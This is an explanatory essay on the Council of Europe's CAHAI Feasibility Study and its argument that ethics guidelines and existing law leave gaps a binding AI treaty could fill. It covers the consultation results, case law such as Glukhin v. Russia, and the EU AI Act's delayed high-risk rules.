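# CAHAI's case for a binding treaty on artificial intelligence

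## The Council of Europe, CAHAI and the argument in outline

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was a committee of government experts that worked for the Council of Europe from 2019 to 2021. Its task was to determine whether a legal framework for artificial intelligence (AI) was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI adopted its main analysis, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), on 17 December 2020. The Study argues that ethics guidelines alone cannot protect people from harmful AI, that existing law applies to AI but leaves gaps, and that a binding treaty could fill them. A successor committee later negotiated such a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024.

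### The organisation and its legal instruments

The Council of Europe is an international organisation based in Strasbourg. European states founded it in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 member states in 2020, including Russia, and has 46 today. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it, as the Council of Europe's *Member States* page explains. It is also separate from the European Council, the EU institution in which national leaders set the Union's priorities. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member countries, while the Council of Europe works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them.

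The Committee of Ministers makes the organisation's decisions. It consists of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies handle much of the business. It created CAHAI, and it alone adopts the organisation's treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of 306 members of national parliaments, debates and makes recommendations but cannot legislate. The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty that every member state has joined. The court's interpretation of the ECHR is final, and its judgments bind the states concerned, according to the Council of Europe's guide to these bodies. People can bring cases there only against states, not companies, which matters for AI because companies build most of it.

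Lawyers use the term soft law for guidelines, principles, recommendations and codes that no one is legally bound to follow. A recommendation of the Committee of Ministers belongs in this category. In April 2020, for example, the ministers invited member states to review their laws on algorithmic systems, and a government that ignored the invitation broke no obligation. (The Parliamentary Assembly also issues "recommendations", but it addresses these to the Committee of Ministers, as requests.)

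A convention is a treaty that usually regulates its subject in some detail and creates rights and obligations, as the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime does. A framework convention is an equally binding treaty, but it sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. The Council of Europe's usual example is its framework convention on national minorities. CAHAI explained in the Study that a person cannot normally go to court on the basis of a framework convention alone, because the state must first pass laws that turn its principles into rights.

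The Council of Europe's treaty glossary defines the steps by which states join a treaty. The Committee of Ministers adopts the text by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these also make up a majority of all its members, and then opens it for signature. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join. Until it ratifies, the treaty does not bind it, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, usually after its parliament has agreed, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. CAHAI pointed out that a state may vote for a convention, sign it and never ratify it. Entry into force can also take years. The 2018 protocol that modernised the Council of Europe's data protection treaty had still not entered into force when CAHAI adopted the Study more than two years later.

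### CAHAI's mandate and members

Before 2019 the Council of Europe had dealt with AI sector by sector. One of its commissions wrote an ethical charter on AI in the courts in December 2018. The Committee of Ministers issued a declaration on manipulation by algorithms in February 2019, and the Commissioner for Human Rights recommended ten steps in May. These were all soft law. On 17 May 2019, in Helsinki, the ministers called for an examination of a more general approach (Council of Europe, 2019). Their deputies approved CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September, with an end date of 31 December 2021.

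The terms of reference, published as the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), instructed the committee to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI took "legal framework" to cover non-binding instruments as well as treaties, so the mandate left open whether the framework should be binding. The Council of Europe's leaflet *CAHAI Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* described the task more specifically as a feasibility study for a "horizontal" instrument (also called "transversal"), meaning one that covers AI across all sectors and can serve as a base for more specialised texts.

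Each member state appointed one or more experts in digital governance and held one vote. Others, including the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), UNESCO and the observer states, could attend and speak but not vote. The observer states were Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States, and the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page also lists Israel. Internet companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers. Gregor Strojin, a state secretary in Slovenia's justice ministry, chaired the committee. The ministers budgeted only one and a half secretariat posts for it.

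In 2020 CAHAI divided its work among three groups, each with up to 20 experts from member states, plus any participants and observers who wished to contribute. The Policy Development Group drafted the Study. The Consultations and Outreach Group identified the interested parties and prepared consultations with them. The Legal Frameworks Group, which first met in February 2021, worked out what a legal instrument might contain. Its co-chairs, Valcke and Villa, explained in *Progress Report* (2021) that the group had produced model provisions, but only to aid discussion and not as a text for negotiation.

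CAHAI drafted the Study quickly. Its Policy Development Group first met on 21 September 2020, and the full committee adopted the Study less than three months later, at an online session that more than 200 people attended, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The ministers had wanted the work to be based on broad consultation, but CAHAI scheduled its main consultation for 2021, after the Study was finished.

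The minutes of that September meeting, the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), show wide support among states for a specific binding instrument combined with non-binding rules for each sector, but a few delegations thought that existing treaties might be enough. They wanted the Study to identify the gaps, "if any", and to prove the need for something new. Much of the Study reads as a response to these delegations.

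### The rules on AI in 2020

By CAHAI's count, four member states had laws on specific AI systems, such as laws on the testing and use of self-driving cars. Two more were preparing laws on AI in recruitment and in automated decisions by public authorities. Twelve member states and four observer states had adopted softer measures, such as ethics charters and voluntary certification. Thirty member states and four observer states had an AI strategy or policy, typically a plan over several years to fund research, train specialists and encourage businesses to use AI. Seven national strategies stressed the need to develop AI in line with ethical requirements and human rights.

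These figures come from a questionnaire that CAHAI sent to its members, observers and participants, with replies up to 30 September 2020. Governments reported on themselves, and any that did not answer fully could be missing from a count. But the proportions are so uneven that a few omissions would hardly change the finding that most governments had a plan for promoting AI and very few had legislated on it.

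CAHAI found no treaty devoted to AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and most existing international initiatives were non-binding. The OECD had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, which inspired principles that the G20 group of large economies endorsed. UNESCO was drafting its own recommendation. The European Commission had announced a legislative proposal for early 2021, which became the EU's AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights did not yet have any case law on AI systems, and CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending there.

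Pressure for a treaty came from within the organisation. On 22 October 2020, eight weeks before CAHAI adopted the Study, a standing committee acting for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed two texts. In the recommendation, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly judged that soft law and self-regulation had "so far proved insufficient". It asked the Committee of Ministers to support a legally binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention", that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and include means of enforcement. In a resolution of the same name, it urged the states in CAHAI to work towards such an instrument and called for an independent oversight body with technical, legal and ethical expertise. The Assembly's call was much firmer than anything CAHAI was then ready to say, and it could not oblige the ministers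 to act, but CAHAI cited it in the Study as highly relevant.

### What sets AI apart

A special instrument for AI makes sense only if AI differs from other technologies in some way that matters to the law. CAHAI named three such differences in the Study: scale, opacity and feedback.

AI systems analyse more data than people can, and do it faster, so any fault in them spreads widely. A system can amplify an existing bias, or discriminate by proxy, as when sorting people by postcode also sorts them by ethnic origin. CAHAI added that every such system makes some errors, and that even with an error rate close to zero, a system applied to millions of people will still harm thousands. For example, a tool that wrongly rejects one benefit claim in a thousand will wrongly reject 5,000 out of five million. An official who made mistakes at the same rate would affect only the people whose cases they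 handled. CAHAI granted that scale can also help, since a good system can catch human errors and biases across just as many cases.

Opacity is mainly a problem with machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data. Even the developers may be unable to trace how it reached a given result. Several parties are also often involved. One firm may supply the data, another may train the model, and a public agency may use it. A person harmed by a bad decision may then be unable to find out why it was made or who is responsible.

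Feedback arises because some systems adjust themselves based on their results. If a system retrains on data from its own biased decisions, the bias is reinforced and becomes hard to detect. In predictive policing, for example, police patrol a district because a program marks it as dangerous. They record more offences there because they are present, and the new records lead the program to rate the district as dangerous again.

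These three features do not apply equally to all AI. CAHAI used a very broad definition that included rule-based expert systems, whose programmers write the rules by hand. Such systems need not be opaque and do not retrain themselves, so CAHAI attributed opacity only to "many" systems and self-adjustment only to "certain" ones. Scale is the only one of the three that nearly every automated system can have, but other things can have it too, such as a badly designed tax form. CAHAI conceded that scale amplifies risks which other technologies and human behaviour also carry. If AI mostly enlarges familiar wrongs such as discrimination, many of which existing law already forbids, then the case for a treaty depends on showing that people cannot make that law work against an AI system.

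### The argument as premises

CAHAI spread its reasoning over ten chapters and never set it out as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction:

1. AI systems can interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
2. States must protect all three, including against harm that private companies cause.
3. Voluntary guidelines cannot discharge that duty.
4. Existing law applies to AI but leaves gaps.
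5. A transversal binding instrument, supplemented by soft law, is a suitable way to fill those gaps.

CAHAI supported the claim that AI can interfere with rights by giving examples tied to particular ones. Some tools that predict whether an offender will commit another crime rely on traits the person shares with others, such as address, income or debts. This is hard to reconcile with the right to a fair trial, which requires a court to consider the individual. Face recognition and other tracking in public can intrude on privacy and deter people from joining protests. The committee also cited targeted disinformation as a threat to democracy, and judges' reliance on systems that no party can examine as a threat to the rule of law. In 2020 research supported some of these concerns, notably that face recognition can discriminate by skin colour and sex. Other examples described what AI could do,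 which is enough to support a claim only that AI *can* interfere.

The states' duty comes mainly from the ECHR. Under the doctrine of positive obligations, a state must actively protect people's rights, including against private parties, as well as refrain from violating them. CAHAI was not quite consistent about how far this duty extends. In one chapter it wrote that states have a duty to ensure that private actors respect human rights, and in another that they "may also have" such an obligation. The duty is easier to establish for individual rights, which the ECHR lists and the court enforces, than for democracy in general.

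CAHAI drew on a commissioned review of 116 documents on ethical AI and concluded that voluntary rules lack effective enforcement. It held that existing law leaves "no legal vacuum" but has gaps, for instance in guarantees of human oversight. These two claims do not establish the need for a new treaty, because states might fill the gaps through national legislation or by amending existing treaties. The argument therefore depends most on its last premise, which CAHAI also worded most carefully, writing that a suitable framework would "likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments.

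CAHAI was equally cautious in the Study's closing request. It invited the Committee of Ministers to take note of the text and to let CAHAI work on the elements of "an appropriate legal framework", which "could include a binding legal instrument, as well as non-binding instruments as appropriate". CAHAI had no doubt that some legal response was needed, and said so on the Study's opening pages, but it left open whether that response had to be a treaty.

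Later summaries tended to drop CAHAI's hedges. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is a plain-language companion to the Study, written at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie also sat on CAHAI's steering bureau. Where CAHAI had said that existing instruments "do not always provide adequate safeguards", Leslie and colleagues wrote that current rules are not adequate and that "a new legal framework is needed". CAHAI did not say that the framework should contain a binding instrument until its final paper, in December 2021.

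## Why CAHAI judged ethics guidelines insufficient

By 2020, governments, companies and universities had published more than a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI. If these were enough to protect people, a treaty would be unnecessary. CAHAI commissioned two ethicists at ETH Zurich to review the guidelines and adopted their main findings in the Study.

### The review of 116 guidelines

For *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) searched four existing collections of guidelines, the websites of 45 leading AI companies and the wider web. They accepted texts in seven languages that set out principles or commitments in prescriptive terms, but excluded legislation, academic articles, official standards and anything from an intergovernmental organisation. Government agencies issued 39 of the remaining 116 documents, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research bodies 28,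 and non-governmental organisations 13. About 40% came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The exclusions ruled out the OECD's recommendation and the Council of Europe's own, so the review provides little information about soft law that governments negotiate.

Ienca and Vayena sorted the contents of the 116 documents into eleven themes, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 101, justice and fairness in 97, the avoidance of harm in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74. Dignity appeared in only 20 and solidarity in 10. Just over half of the documents (62) called for respect for human rights. These counts don't measure how much weight the writers gave each theme.

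The guidelines differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Many called for "responsible" AI, for example, but few defined responsibility, and different guidelines assigned it to developers, designers or the whole industry. Some recommendations also conflicted. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people must be able to withhold their data to protect their privacy.

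Transparency was the most popular principle, but guidelines differed on what it meant and how to achieve it. Ienca and Vayena defined the theme widely, to include explainability, communication and disclosure. In some guidelines, it meant that experts should be able to understand how a system reaches its results. In others, it meant openness about the people behind the system, such as a ban on conflicts of interest between developers and the bodies that oversee them. Companies tended to favour technical tools for interpreting a system's output, and data protection authorities audits.

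In the Study, CAHAI mentioned publishing source code, opening the training data to inspection or audit, and "some other means" of transparency. An agency could do any one of these and truthfully say that it was being transparent, but each would help different people. Suppose a public agency uses a machine-learning system to reject a claim for housing benefit. The claimant would learn almost nothing from the source code, because the system derived its rules from data. An auditor who examined the data might discover a bias against an ethnic group, but the claimant would still not know why this claim had failed. A written explanation would help the claimant to appeal, but would reveal little about the pattern across thousands of cases.

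This evidence only partly supports CAHAI. A treaty that required "transparency" without defining it would be just as open to interpretation, and Ienca and Vayena warned that binding rules would probably cause public disagreement too. The advantage of law is that a parliament has the authority to choose a meaning when it legislates, as does a court when a dispute arises. The review also examined what guidelines contained but not what companies did after adopting them. Its counts therefore cannot confirm its conclusion that soft law should not replace mandatory rules, which is a judgement about incentives.

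### CAHAI's four reasons

CAHAI gave four reasons for not relying on guidelines, across two chapters of the Study. The simplest is that compliance depends entirely on the goodwill of those involved. This is true by definition of any rule without legal force, so it shows only that guidelines *can* fail. Yet companies follow many voluntary technical standards, such as those for security, because their customers expect it.

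Companies may not keep acting voluntarily when their interests differ from those of the people their systems affect. A firm that sells recruitment software, for example, is paid by employers, not by the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. CAHAI saw a particular risk that such companies would use self-regulation to avoid binding rules. Leslie and colleagues wrote that many organisations had used their internal guidance to argue against legislation. But CAHAI also cited statements by Microsoft and IBM in favour of regulation.

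A separate problem is that ethics guidelines are not enforceable when a company fails to comply. A rejected applicant generally cannot sue a firm for ignoring its own ethics charter, and a regulator generally cannot fine it. Even if most companies behaved well, people harmed by the others would still need a remedy.

CAHAI's remaining reason is that a company's promise cannot legally fulfil the state's own positive obligations under the ECHR. This argument is sound but limited, because the European Court of Human Rights often leaves states a choice of means. A state might therefore meet its obligations by enforcing its existing laws on discrimination or privacy, with guidelines to help companies follow them. CAHAI's firmest statement that states must make private actors respect human rights also cites a weak authority, the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These are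 themselves soft law, so the binding force has to come from the ECHR.

CAHAI still gave soft law a substantial role. It noted that guidelines are flexible, take effect at once, appeal widely and are easy to revise. National authorities could approve codes of conduct, labels and certification schemes that spell out a treaty's general terms for each sector. Companies could build these into their purchasing and auditing, and rating agencies could rank them yearly on compliance. CAHAI cautioned that certifiers also make mistakes, and thought soft law worked best where the parties' interests were aligned and there was no substantive risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

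### The 2021 consultation

After adopting the Study, CAHAI consulted outside organisations from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) records 260 responses, 234 of them from Europe. Civil society groups sent 31%, public authorities 28%, academics and scientists 20% and businesses 19%.

Of these respondents, 75.5% disagreed that self-regulation by companies is more efficient than government regulation at preventing violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and 85% disagreed that it is sufficient. Only 16 respondents thought it was sufficient. About 50 responses came from businesses, so even if all 16 were businesses, about two-thirds of the business respondents did not call self-regulation sufficient.

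CAHAI also asked how states should treat systems that pose different levels of risk:

| Risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, high probability | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% | 5.4% |
| High risk, low probability | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Low risk, high probability | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% | 28.5% |

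Support for binding law was lowest for the most dangerous systems only because so many respondents wanted to ban or suspend them. CAHAI did not ask about low-risk, low-probability systems, for which more respondents would presumably have accepted self-regulation. *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), by the European civil society organisation ECNL, mistakenly reports the 58% in the last row as support for binding law even for low-risk, low-probability systems.

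The figures show what respondents thought, but they cannot prove that voluntary rules fail. The organisations chose to take part, and those that want regulation have more reason to respond. ECNL mentioned "significant awareness raising efforts" by civil society, which was the largest group of respondents. While the consultation was open, GPD (2021), a human rights organisation, complained that CAHAI had excluded individuals, done little to publicise the exercise outside Europe and asked people to agree or disagree with broad statements without letting them explain.

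Even a perfectly representative sample would measure only beliefs. To test the premise, researchers would have to compare the harm that similar AI systems do under voluntary and under binding rules. The consultation did not collect such data.

### The defence of soft law

Defenders of soft law point to what they call the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than legislators can act. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant called it a "second-best approach" that would fill the gap until legislation arrived, and counted the lack of enforceability among its serious deficiencies.

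*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out when soft law is preferable in international cooperation. It suits parties that face great uncertainty, need to act fast or cannot agree on anything binding, all of which describe AI in 2020 fairly well. But the paper also says that soft law suits parties that gain more from cooperating than from defecting, or whose actions barely affect outsiders. Neither is true when a developer saves money by skipping a safeguard and strangers suffer the harm, which supports CAHAI's case. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, is sympathetic to soft law but says its most cited weakness is its reliance on aligned incentives.

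Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that some of this scholarship, the articles in their special issue on soft law, came from a project funded by the Charles Koch Foundation, which is known to prefer light regulation. That is a reason to read the work carefully, but it does not refute the argument about speed, which later events have strengthened. The Council of Europe took almost four years to get from the Study to a treaty open for signature, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime.

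CAHAI replied that a treaty would fix general principles that change slowly, while sectoral instruments, which are easier to revise, would supply the detail. This meets the objection, but the more general the principles are, the more they resemble the guidelines that CAHAI judged insufficient. Critics later said much the same of the Convention. The speed of soft law also has a drawback that CAHAI did not stress. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, pointed out that governments that use soft law in place of legislation can weaken the role of parliaments and neglect the views of the public.

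### From guidelines to domestic law

Soft law can also help prepare binding rules. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traced requirements in the EU's AI Act back to the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. On this view, guidelines let governments try out ideas, such as risk assessments, before making them compulsory. Pasqua still agreed with CAHAI that only binding law can prohibit abusive uses of AI and give victims a remedy.

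Burri argued in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that a substantial AI treaty would be hard to achieve, a conclusion less welcome to CAHAI. Engineers' associations, companies and civil society groups had developed ethical norms for AI within a few years, without much help from states. The European Commission then absorbed these norms into its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Burri called this process norm diffusion and argued that it had made international law a "bystander". By the time states negotiated a treaty, their legislatures would already have committed themselves. The treaty could only restate a consensus that others had reached, and states would feel less pressure to comply with it.

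Burri's argument challenges the choice of a treaty, but it does not support relying on voluntary guidelines. If ethical norms became effective by turning into law, CAHAI was right that something binding had to follow them. Burri also thought the norms remained soft in legal form, because the Commission's proposal left providers of AI systems to manage the risks and judge which were tolerable. That fits what Ienca and Vayena found: legislators who borrow a principle whose meaning is disputed must either settle the meaning or leave others to do so.

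Burri was right about the timing, because the EU adopted the AI Act shortly before the Council of Europe opened the Convention for signature in September 2024. But states did conclude a treaty, so the accuracy of the prediction now depends on whether that treaty is substantial.

### Voluntary commitments under competition

A recent case tests CAHAI's claim about goodwill. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a policy on catastrophic risks from its AI. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version of this "voluntary framework" without the pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

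Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic changed the rule openly, but that makes little difference to anyone who relied on the pledge, because the company was free to withdraw it once it became burdensome.

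The pledge concerned catastrophes, while most of the Study concerns everyday harms, but the reasons Anthropic gave apply more widely. They suggest that goodwill may not be enough, because a careful company may lose business to careless ones. A rule that binds them all would remove that risk, but a treaty could do this only if the states where the main competitors are based ratified and enforced it.

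Anthropic has kept at least one of its other promises. It committed to regular updates in its original policy, and its list of versions shows that it has made them, including three between April and May 2026. GovAI noted that each version up to 2025 also repeated the promise to appoint an officer responsible for the policy, though this does not prove that Anthropic kept it. Such procedural steps burden a company far less than halting development would. One company's record is weak evidence, but it fits CAHAI's view that soft law works best where it does not conflict with a company's interests.

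According to GovAI, voluntary policies of this kind later served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. None of these laws needed a Council of Europe treaty. The weakness of voluntary commitments is therefore an argument for binding rules, which states can also make through domestic law.

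## Gaps in existing law and the options for filling them

Plenty of binding law already applied to AI in 2020, so the weakness of guidelines does not by itself justify a treaty. A bank whose software turned women down for loans broke the same discrimination laws as a bank whose clerks did so. In the Council of Europe's Study, CAHAI accepted that there was "no legal vacuum", but argued that the law had gaps where existing rules covered risks too vaguely or not at all.

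### What existing treaties left out

CAHAI took much of this argument from *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (Mantelero, 2020), a background paper by a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Mantelero surveyed the Council of Europe's departments and then examined treaties on data protection, health, democracy and justice. States had written these treaties "in a pre-AI era", which might make them less effective against AI's particular problems.

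Mantelero's results varied by field. In health, the main treaty is the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine. Mantelero found that its specific safeguards, such as those for research participants, needed no changes, although complex AI could make it harder for patients to give meaningful consent. The newer data protection rules did not directly address some of AI's challenges. Democracy and justice had no comprehensive treaty, and no existing instrument had specific provisions on the new forms of online disinformation in elections. Mantelero's main aim was to extract principles for future AI regulation, so the analysis is better evidence of what the treaties omitted than of whether states needed another treaty.

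The first gap on CAHAI's list is that some rights are too general to apply predictably. For example, it is unclear whether the right to a fair trial lets a defendant examine the software behind a piece of evidence. If judges in different countries answer differently, people receive unequal protection. CAHAI proposed to spell such rights out, and to derive from the ban on discrimination a duty to look for and reduce bias throughout a system's life. It granted that broad wording is "not problematic as such". Broad wording is also why the ECHR, signed in 1950, can apply to AI.

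Existing law did not explicitly guarantee some important safeguards. CAHAI named human oversight, technical robustness (roughly, that a system works reliably), transparency and explainability. It wanted these safeguards to apply whether or not a system uses personal data. It treated them as a precondition for other rights, because people who cannot find out how a system reached a decision can rarely show that the decision was discriminatory.

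The law also did not adequately cover what developers and users of AI must do, or whether they are competent to do it. CAHAI compared AI with medicine, where society expects evidence that a treatment works and does not put patients at undue risk. By the same standard, a face recognition system for the police should identify people accurately and about equally well across races.

Harm to elections and institutions is hard to challenge in court. A voter who sees a false advertisement has suffered little that a judge could remedy, even if thousands of such advertisements change the election result. Individuals can sue over their own rights, but CAHAI found the equivalent protections for democracy and the rule of law "underdeveloped". It wanted public bodies to oversee AI systems that could cause such harm, under clear legal duties.

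Finally, CAHAI argued that unclear law discourages useful innovation, and that the lack of common rules hampers cross-border trade in AI. Small countries are especially exposed because they depend on their neighbours' regulation. CAHAI gave no figures for the innovation or trade lost. Still, this gap most needs international action, since a national parliament could do much to fill the others on its own.

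CAHAI did not find gaps in every area it examined. On compensation for damage, it noted that opaque systems can make a victim's claim hard to prove, but thought the existing burden of proof could generally produce reasonable results.

### An example: fraud scoring

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a machine-learning system to score claimants' risk of fraud. The system gives high scores to people who have moved house twice in a year and submit their forms at night. The office suspends their payments. An official must approve each suspension, and does so in a few seconds.

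Much discrimination law protects a fixed list of characteristics, such as ethnicity, sex and disability. People who move often and fill in forms at night are not on any such list. A study that CAHAI cited found that these laws do not apply when a system sorts people into a group that does not correlate with a protected characteristic. If most of the group were migrants of one ethnic origin, a claimant could allege indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. But the claimant would need figures for the whole group, which only the office using the system has. The ECHR's list is open-ended, so a claim under it might succeed, though the claimant would still have to discover how the system had sorted people. CAHAI also cited a proposal by the legal scholars Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius for a general discrimination clause that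 people could invoke in such cases.

Data protection law offers more protection. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as modernised in 2018, would apply because the scores use personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests "solely" on automated processing. Losing a benefit is significant, but the office could argue that the official made the decision. CAHAI warned that even a very limited human review, by someone who is rushed or trusts the machine, could make this right worthless. A court might refuse to count a few seconds as a review, but the claimant would first have to prove that the official spent no longer than that.

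The treaty covers only personal data. If the office instead fed the system anonymous statistics about neighbourhoods to decide where to send inspectors, the treaty would not cover that decision, even though it would affect the residents of the chosen districts.

CAHAI seems to overstate the gap in the law on explanations. It wrote that neither Convention 108+ nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained an explicit right to an explanation. But Mantelero cited Convention 108+ for a right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind a decision process whose results are applied to the person asking. Mantelero's wording does not limit this right to fully automated decisions, so the claimant might learn about the night-time forms even though an official had signed the suspension. Knowing the reason would help with an appeal but would not make the reason unlawful. In 2020, the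 claimant would also have had to rely on national law or the GDPR because Convention 108+ was not yet in force.

### Could courts close the gaps?

One objection to a binding treaty is that judges regularly apply general rights to new technology. CAHAI acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights might well read some of the proposed AI rights into the ECHR. In CAHAI's 2021 consultation, 74% of respondents found existing instruments insufficient, but they answered before two important rulings.

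The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerns a protest in August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. The police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of the demonstration. Glukhin alleged that the police had used face recognition twice, first on the Telegram images and then through live cameras in the underground.

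Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could not prove directly that they had used it to identify him. The judges accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how quickly he was identified and the government had not denied it. They ruled that using face recognition against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence violated the right to private life. They also held that states which use the technology need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, above all for live systems. Russian law set no limits on when the police could use it or whom they could target, and the government pointed to no procedure for authorising or supervising its use.

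The ruling makes rights somewhat clearer for people under police surveillance in ECHR member states. It does little about companies, and the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether face recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, stressed that the Court required rules and safeguards but did not find that the technology itself violates fundamental rights. Courts also make law slowly. Almost four years passed between the arrest and the judgment in this case, and by then Russia had stopped communicating with the Court. A government that offered a plausible alternative explanation of how the police identified the applicant might have won on the facts.

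On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on how a firm must explain an automated credit assessment. An Austrian telephone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on such an assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It might, for instance, say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

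This settles part of the disagreement about transparency that Ienca and Vayena found in ethics guidelines, and it binds courts throughout the EU. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) ties the duty to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which, like Convention 108+, uses the word "solely". The benefits claimant could therefore face the same argument about the official's approval. It is encouraging for the claimant that the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, even though the telephone company refused the contract. A company that passes a score on to someone else can therefore still have to explain it.

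### What the AI Act adds

Ordinary legislation has gone further than the courts. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Tech Jack Solutions, these include documentation, automatic logging, accuracy, robustness and human oversight that allows "meaningful intervention". The requirements come close to the guarantees that CAHAI found missing. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to decide on public benefits, so it would probably cover the fraud-scoring system, where an official who approves suspensions in seconds has little time for meaningful intervention.

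Most of this protection has not yet taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. A treaty would not have avoided these problems, because it too would depend on states to build the necessary institutions.

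Systems already in use have even longer to comply. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules will cover older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the city installed its fraud-scoring system in 2025 and left it unchanged, claimants might have to wait until then for it to comply. A private company with a similarly old, unchanged system might never have to comply.

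The delay does not affect the whole Act. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act's transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate text, sound or images had until 2 December 2026 to meet the rule on marking their output. Marking may help voters recognise fabricated material, but it does not give anyone a way to challenge an election distorted by that material.

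The Act also does little for groups that match no protected characteristic. The 2026 amendments let more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The European Union justified the change partly by the risk of biased scoring tools shutting groups out of public services. The city could therefore check whether its system harmed one ethnic group more than others. But if it found no such pattern, people who fill in forms at night would still struggle to show that anyone had wronged them.

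The AI Act's other limit is geographic. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies outside the EU when their systems' output is used inside it, and affected people located in the EU. It does not directly protect a benefits claimant in Serbia or Turkey. Nineteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members are outside the EU, and for their residents most of the gaps listed in the Study remained after the Act, unless national law had filled them. The case for a treaty has weakened inside the EU since 2020 but has changed much less elsewhere.

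### The options CAHAI compared

CAHAI considered only what the Council of Europe itself could do, as its mandate required. It therefore did not compare a treaty with 47 parliaments legislating separately, except to point out the drawbacks of fragmented law.

One option was to add rights concerning AI to the ECHR, the organisation's most powerful treaty, through an additional protocol. States would not have to wait for a suitable case to reach Strasbourg, and nobody could accuse the judges of inventing the rights. The benefits claimant could eventually take the state to the European Court of Human Rights. But CAHAI thought a protocol unsuitable for detailed requirements, such as how a developer should test a system. It would bind only the states that ratified it, and it would send technical disputes to an already overburdened court that might lack the expertise.

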